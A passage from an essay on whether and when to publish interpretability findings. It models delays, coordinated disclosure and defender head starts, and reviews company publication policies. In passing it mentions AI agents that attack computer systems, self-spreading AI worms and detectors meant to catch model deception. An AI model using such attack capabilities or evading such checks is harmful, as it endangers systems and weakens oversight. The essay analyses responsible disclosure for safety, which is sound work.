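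People who fear loss of control want a delay to give safety researchers more time. It often gives them less than its length suggests, because a one-time gain is worth the same to a developer whenever it is adopted, provided that this happens early enough. Let *T* be the month in which the leader would reach a dangerous capability without the finding, and Δ the number of months the finding saves. If the leader learns of it in month *d* and needs *L* months to build it into a model, the capability arrives in month

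min(*T*, max(*d* + *L*, *T* − Δ))

In the earlier example, a leader that needs ten times its present effective compute gets there in *T* = 11 months. Suppose the finding makes the leader's training 1.5 times as efficient, which saves 1.9 months, and takes three months to build in. The leader then arrives after 9.1 months whether it learns of the finding at once or in month 6, so a six-month delay doesn't slow it down. If it learns of the finding in month 7, it arrives in month 10, and from month 8 onwards the finding comes too late to help.

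This leaves out the extra experiments a leader could run with the savings in the meantime, so even a short delay may help slightly. If AI agents let the leader incorporate the finding in one month instead of three, the delay would have to exceed eight months to have any effect.

Misuse, by contrast, can begin on the day a finding is published, because some findings apply to weights that people have already downloaded. Delaying publication by a month then postpones the harm by a month, unless somebody else makes the same finding first. The delay makes people safer afterwards only if someone uses the time to repair safeguards or build defences.

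In software security, someone who finds a flaw customarily tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. This is called coordinated disclosure. Barez and colleagues recommend a similar practice for interpretability, in which researchers who have worked out in detail how a deployed model fails help its developer fix the problem before releasing the analysis. They also recommend that some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour not be published at all.

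Barez and colleagues' advice to tell the developer first is compatible with their opposition to restricting interpretability research as such, because it covers only specific weaknesses in specific models. It suits the misuse concern best, since the developer learns of a weakness before potential attackers do. Someone who fears loss of control can usually accept it too, because knowing why a safeguard fails rarely makes a model more capable. The advice helps little when the weights are already public, since the developer can fix the next version but not the copies people already have.

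When no single company can fix a danger, researchers may have to report it to someone else. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) studies malicious programs that use AI to spread and adapt. The researchers informed several Canadian government bodies, and those conversations influenced their containment strategy, pre-publication review and choice of what to publish. They plan to release their test environment and document how they contained the worms. A government body that trains no frontier models is a useful first reader, because neither misalignment nor misuse concerns give much reason to object to sharing the work with it.

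Such care seems to be rare in related work. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers about AI agents that attack computer systems. It finds only three whose researchers had contacted the model's provider about dangerous capabilities they had observed. Half of the papers came with source code or prompts. Of these, 70% acknowledged that the work could also serve attackers, compared with 44% of the rest. Not releasing code is evidently a poor sign of concern about misuse, and some researchers may just not have got round to it.

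Commey gives an exact condition for a defender's head start to work. Defenders must put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per month, attackers find a substitute at a rate of *λ* per month, and the release comes after *τ* months. If both waiting times are random with constant rates, the chance of success is

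*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The table applies this to an interpretability finding, with invented numbers.

| Defenders need, on average | Attackers need, on average | Public release after | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 8 months | 6 months | 53% |
| 5 months | 8 months | 12 months | 60% |
| 2.5 months | 8 months | 6 months | 73% |
| 5 months | 4 months | 6 months | 41% |

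Doubling the delay raises the chance by only 7 percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it by 20. A team that fears misuse should therefore put at least as much effort into explaining the finding to defenders as into keeping it from everyone else.

### A finding that helps large models most

Suppose an independent team discovers why very large models waste some of their capacity. The fix, which is the one in the timing example, makes the leader's training 1.5 times as efficient and saves the leader 1.9 months, but does nothing for small models. The team can publish immediately, publish after six months, share the finding with a trusted group of safety researchers, or release nothing.

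The score used to choose projects also works here. If publication doesn't affect diffusion, the score is the safety benefit *B* minus *u* for each of the *x* months that the frontier moves forward, or *B* − *ux*. Suppose an open paper has a benefit of 1, and sharing the work only with the trusted circle has a benefit of 0.4 because fewer people can build on it. The delayed paper has a benefit of 0.5 because, when it comes out, more than half of the time before the dangerous capability arrives will have passed. Assume that nobody else makes the discovery in time, and that there is a 20% chance that someone in the circle immediately tells a leading developer.

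| Option | *B* | *x* | Score if *u* = 2 (fears loss of control) | Score if *u* = 0.2 (fears misuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open paper | 1 | 1.9 | −2.8 | 0.62 |
| Paper after six months | 0.5 | 1.9 | −3.3 | 0.12 |
| Trusted circle | 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.36 | 0.32 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who fears misuse publishes at once, while someone who fears loss of control releases nothing, or shares the finding only with the trusted circle if the chance of a leak is below about 10%. For both, the six-month delay is worse than an open paper, because it holds up safety researchers and the leading developer still gets the finding in time to use it.

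Two things could reverse these decisions. First, secrecy protects very little if the leading developer would probably find the remedy by itself within six months. With *u* = 2, an open paper scores above zero once the chance of that exceeds about 74%. Second, a developer of large open-weight models might also adopt the remedy, which matters to the person who fears misuse. If adoption brings that developer's next release forward by one month, and this person requires a benefit of 2 to accept each month of faster diffusion, the open paper's score falls from 0.62 to −1.38.

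The decision also changes if the team works for the leading developer. The 1.9 months are then lost whichever option it chooses, so the person who fears loss of control may as well publish and let safety researchers elsewhere benefit.

### A method that makes small models much stronger

Now suppose the team finds a method that greatly strengthens small models and works on weights that people have already downloaded. With it, a model on a gaming computer can do hacking tasks that used to require a far larger model. Assume that defenders need five months to prepare once they know about the method, and that someone else will discover and publish it in month 8 if the team stays silent.

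| What the team does | Attackers have the method from | Defenders are ready by | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | Month 0 | Month 5 | 5 |
| Publishes after six months, without warning anyone | Month 6 | Month 11 | 5 |
| Warns defenders now and publishes after six months | Month 6 | Month 5 | 0 |
| Tells only a trusted circle of safety researchers | Month 8 | Month 13 | 5 |
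| Releases nothing | Month 8 | Month 13 | 5 |

Secrecy without a warning only delays the five months of exposure. Someone who fears misuse should therefore warn defenders now and publish later. These defenders include software makers and the leading AI developers, whose stronger models could find the flaws first. The plan is less safe than the table suggests, because real waiting times vary. If the table's numbers are treated as averages, the earlier formula gives the plan only a 53% chance of success.

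Someone who fears loss of control would probably publish at once if the method fails on large models, unless it lets leading developers run many more experiments. By the earlier estimate, doubling the number of experiments could bring the leader's next capability forward by up to 1.7 months, nearly as much as in the previous case. With such a method, this person would prefer to warn software makers and government bodies but not the leading developers.

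The disagreement is sharpest when a finding improves models of every size by the same amount, because it then helps both leading developers and attackers. Someone worried about misuse wants the leading developers to hear first, while someone worried about misalignment wants them to hear last. Both could accept an early warning to organisations that defend software or study safety and do not train large models themselves.

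### What secrecy costs

The examples assume a value for the benefit of openness, but nobody knows the true value. One participant in the online debate feared that outsiders would assume the worst about a field that went silent, and that people would not join a field without a visible community. Losing those recruits matters more the further away dangerous systems are. A student who discovers interpretability today may contribute little if such systems are a year away, but could do a decade of research if they are thirteen years away.

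Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, two of them on interpretability. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and only Navaie classified the papers, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 28%. Publication doesn't guarantee checking, but it lets outsiders check, whereas members of a small circle may share the same assumptions. A false belief that a detector catches deception could do more harm than a modest efficiency gain.

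Secrecy stops helping once other people make the same discovery. Researchers in several places noticed attention sinks at about the same time, and AI agents can now search for improvements across thousands of training runs. If agents cut the average time until attackers make the discovery from eight months to four, the chance that defenders finish first falls from 53% to 41%. Secrecy then protects less, and warning defenders early becomes more urgent.

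Faster rediscovery also weakens the case for secrecy made by people who fear loss of control. The leading developers have the most compute to run research agents, so they may well rediscover a finding first. If they do, an outside team that stays silent is withholding the finding from other safety researchers when the leading developers already have it.

### Publication policies in 2025 and 2026

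The companies that publish much of this research have become more secretive, mainly to protect their business. Current and former Google DeepMind employees told the *Financial Times* that managers had delayed some papers by up to six months and blocked others, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Papers with information that might interest competitors get a stricter review. One researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper for general use today.

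An embargo of this kind keeps a finding from Google's rivals, but Google can still use it. In the example of the large-model finding, six months would be too short to slow even the rivals. The embargo also does little to prevent misuse unless Google warns defenders too.

Many AI companies publish little in scientific journals and archives. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, describes a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis of 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion. Over half had never led a paper or preprint. Only eight of OpenAI's about 4,500 employees had led five or more. The study underestimates how much companies disclose because it did not count blog posts and technical reports, in which many now announce their work.

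Outside researchers given access to a company's models may not be free to publish what they find. Anthropic's Amodei has said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has endorsed their editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Another person said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. This is especially likely with interpretability findings, since a description of how a model reaches its answers may both provide evidence about its safety and help others build a better model.

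Academic conferences, by contrast, encourage researchers to share details of their work. Navaie mentions the reproducibility programme of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as part of a movement to have authors supply code, data and training settings so that others can check their results. Those details also make a method easier to copy.

Navaie proposes a compromise with four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with sensitive details removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer would have to approve any restriction and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. A public log would list each restriction, the kind of material it covers and who signed it, and anyone could challenge the restriction. These rules would stop a company from quietly using safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

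Before approving a restriction, the committee would have to write down who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale. That record would suit someone worried about misuse, but someone worried about loss of control would also need it to cover leading developers that could lawfully use the material to build a stronger model.
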